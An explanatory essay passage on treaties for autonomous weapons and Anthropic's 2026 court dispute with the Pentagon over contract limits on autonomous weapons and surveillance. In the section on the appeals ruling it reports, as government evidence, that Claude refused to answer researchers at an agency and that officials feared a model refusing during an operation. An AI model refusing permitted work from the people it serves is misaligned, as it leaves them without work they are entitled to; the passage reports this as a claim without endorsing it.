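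### Is existing law enough?

Governments that oppose a treaty say that the laws of war apply to every weapon. A commander who sends a drone into a crowded market, knowing that it can't recognise civilians, already breaks the law. A broad treaty could also ban existing missile defences. If Ronald Arkin is right that machines could become better than soldiers at sparing civilians, a ban might lead to more civilian deaths.

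A treaty requiring human checkpoints would also be hard to enforce. A drone that waits for a pilot to choose the target may look identical to one that chooses for itself, and an army could switch between the two by changing the software. States that complied with the treaty might then face enemies who only pretended to comply.

Supporters of a treaty reply that existing rules do not specify how much human judgment is enough. Prosecutors also struggle to convict anyone of a war crime when nobody intended the weapon's error. As the technology becomes cheaper, human rights groups fear that armed groups or repressive governments could program a swarm of drones to attack, for example, everyone who carries a poster. A treaty wouldn't stop a militia from writing such software, but it could discourage manufacturers and governments from supplying it.

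Supporters of a treaty have the better argument on human checkpoints. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, but they leave open whether one careful decision at launch can cover every strike in the next six hours. A treaty could settle this by setting a maximum duration or banning the targeting of people, even if it did not restrict missile defence.

Difficulty of enforcement is a better reason for doubt, though it is less serious for limits that leave physical evidence. Inspectors can see from a wreck whether a drone had an antenna, as investigators did with the Russian drones in Ukraine, but not what its operator approved. A rule requiring a working link on every drone that can target people would therefore be easier to check than a rule about judgment. Because links can be jammed, the rule would also need Bell's condition that a drone should normally not attack after losing its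 link.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might influence the strongest military powers even if they don't join. In 1997, countries frustrated with the UN process negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines outside it. The United States never ratified the ban but over time stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have since left that treaty because they fear an invasion. States that feel equally threatened might leave a treaty on autonomous weapons when it is most needed.

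### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A company that supplies AI can also try to impose limits by contract. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had a contract with the Pentagon that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight.

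On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which allowed the department to keep its products out of defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

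In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation under the first statute was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

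The two statutes define a supply chain risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person". The majority in Washington therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It also concluded that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

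The government's evidence included a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the majority found this fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

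Each side has a serious point. An army has to know that its tools will work in battle, and most people would rather have elected governments than companies decide how to fight a war. But Anthropic knows a great deal about how its models fail, and its restriction on weapons went beyond existing rules. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them. Neither court had to decide whether a person should approve a strike.

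The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favoured the executive.

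Such contracts might not be workable even if Anthropic wins. Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The Pentagon can also buy from a supplier that asks for no restrictions. Until that changes, a company that wants a person to approve each strike would have to persuade Congress to require it.
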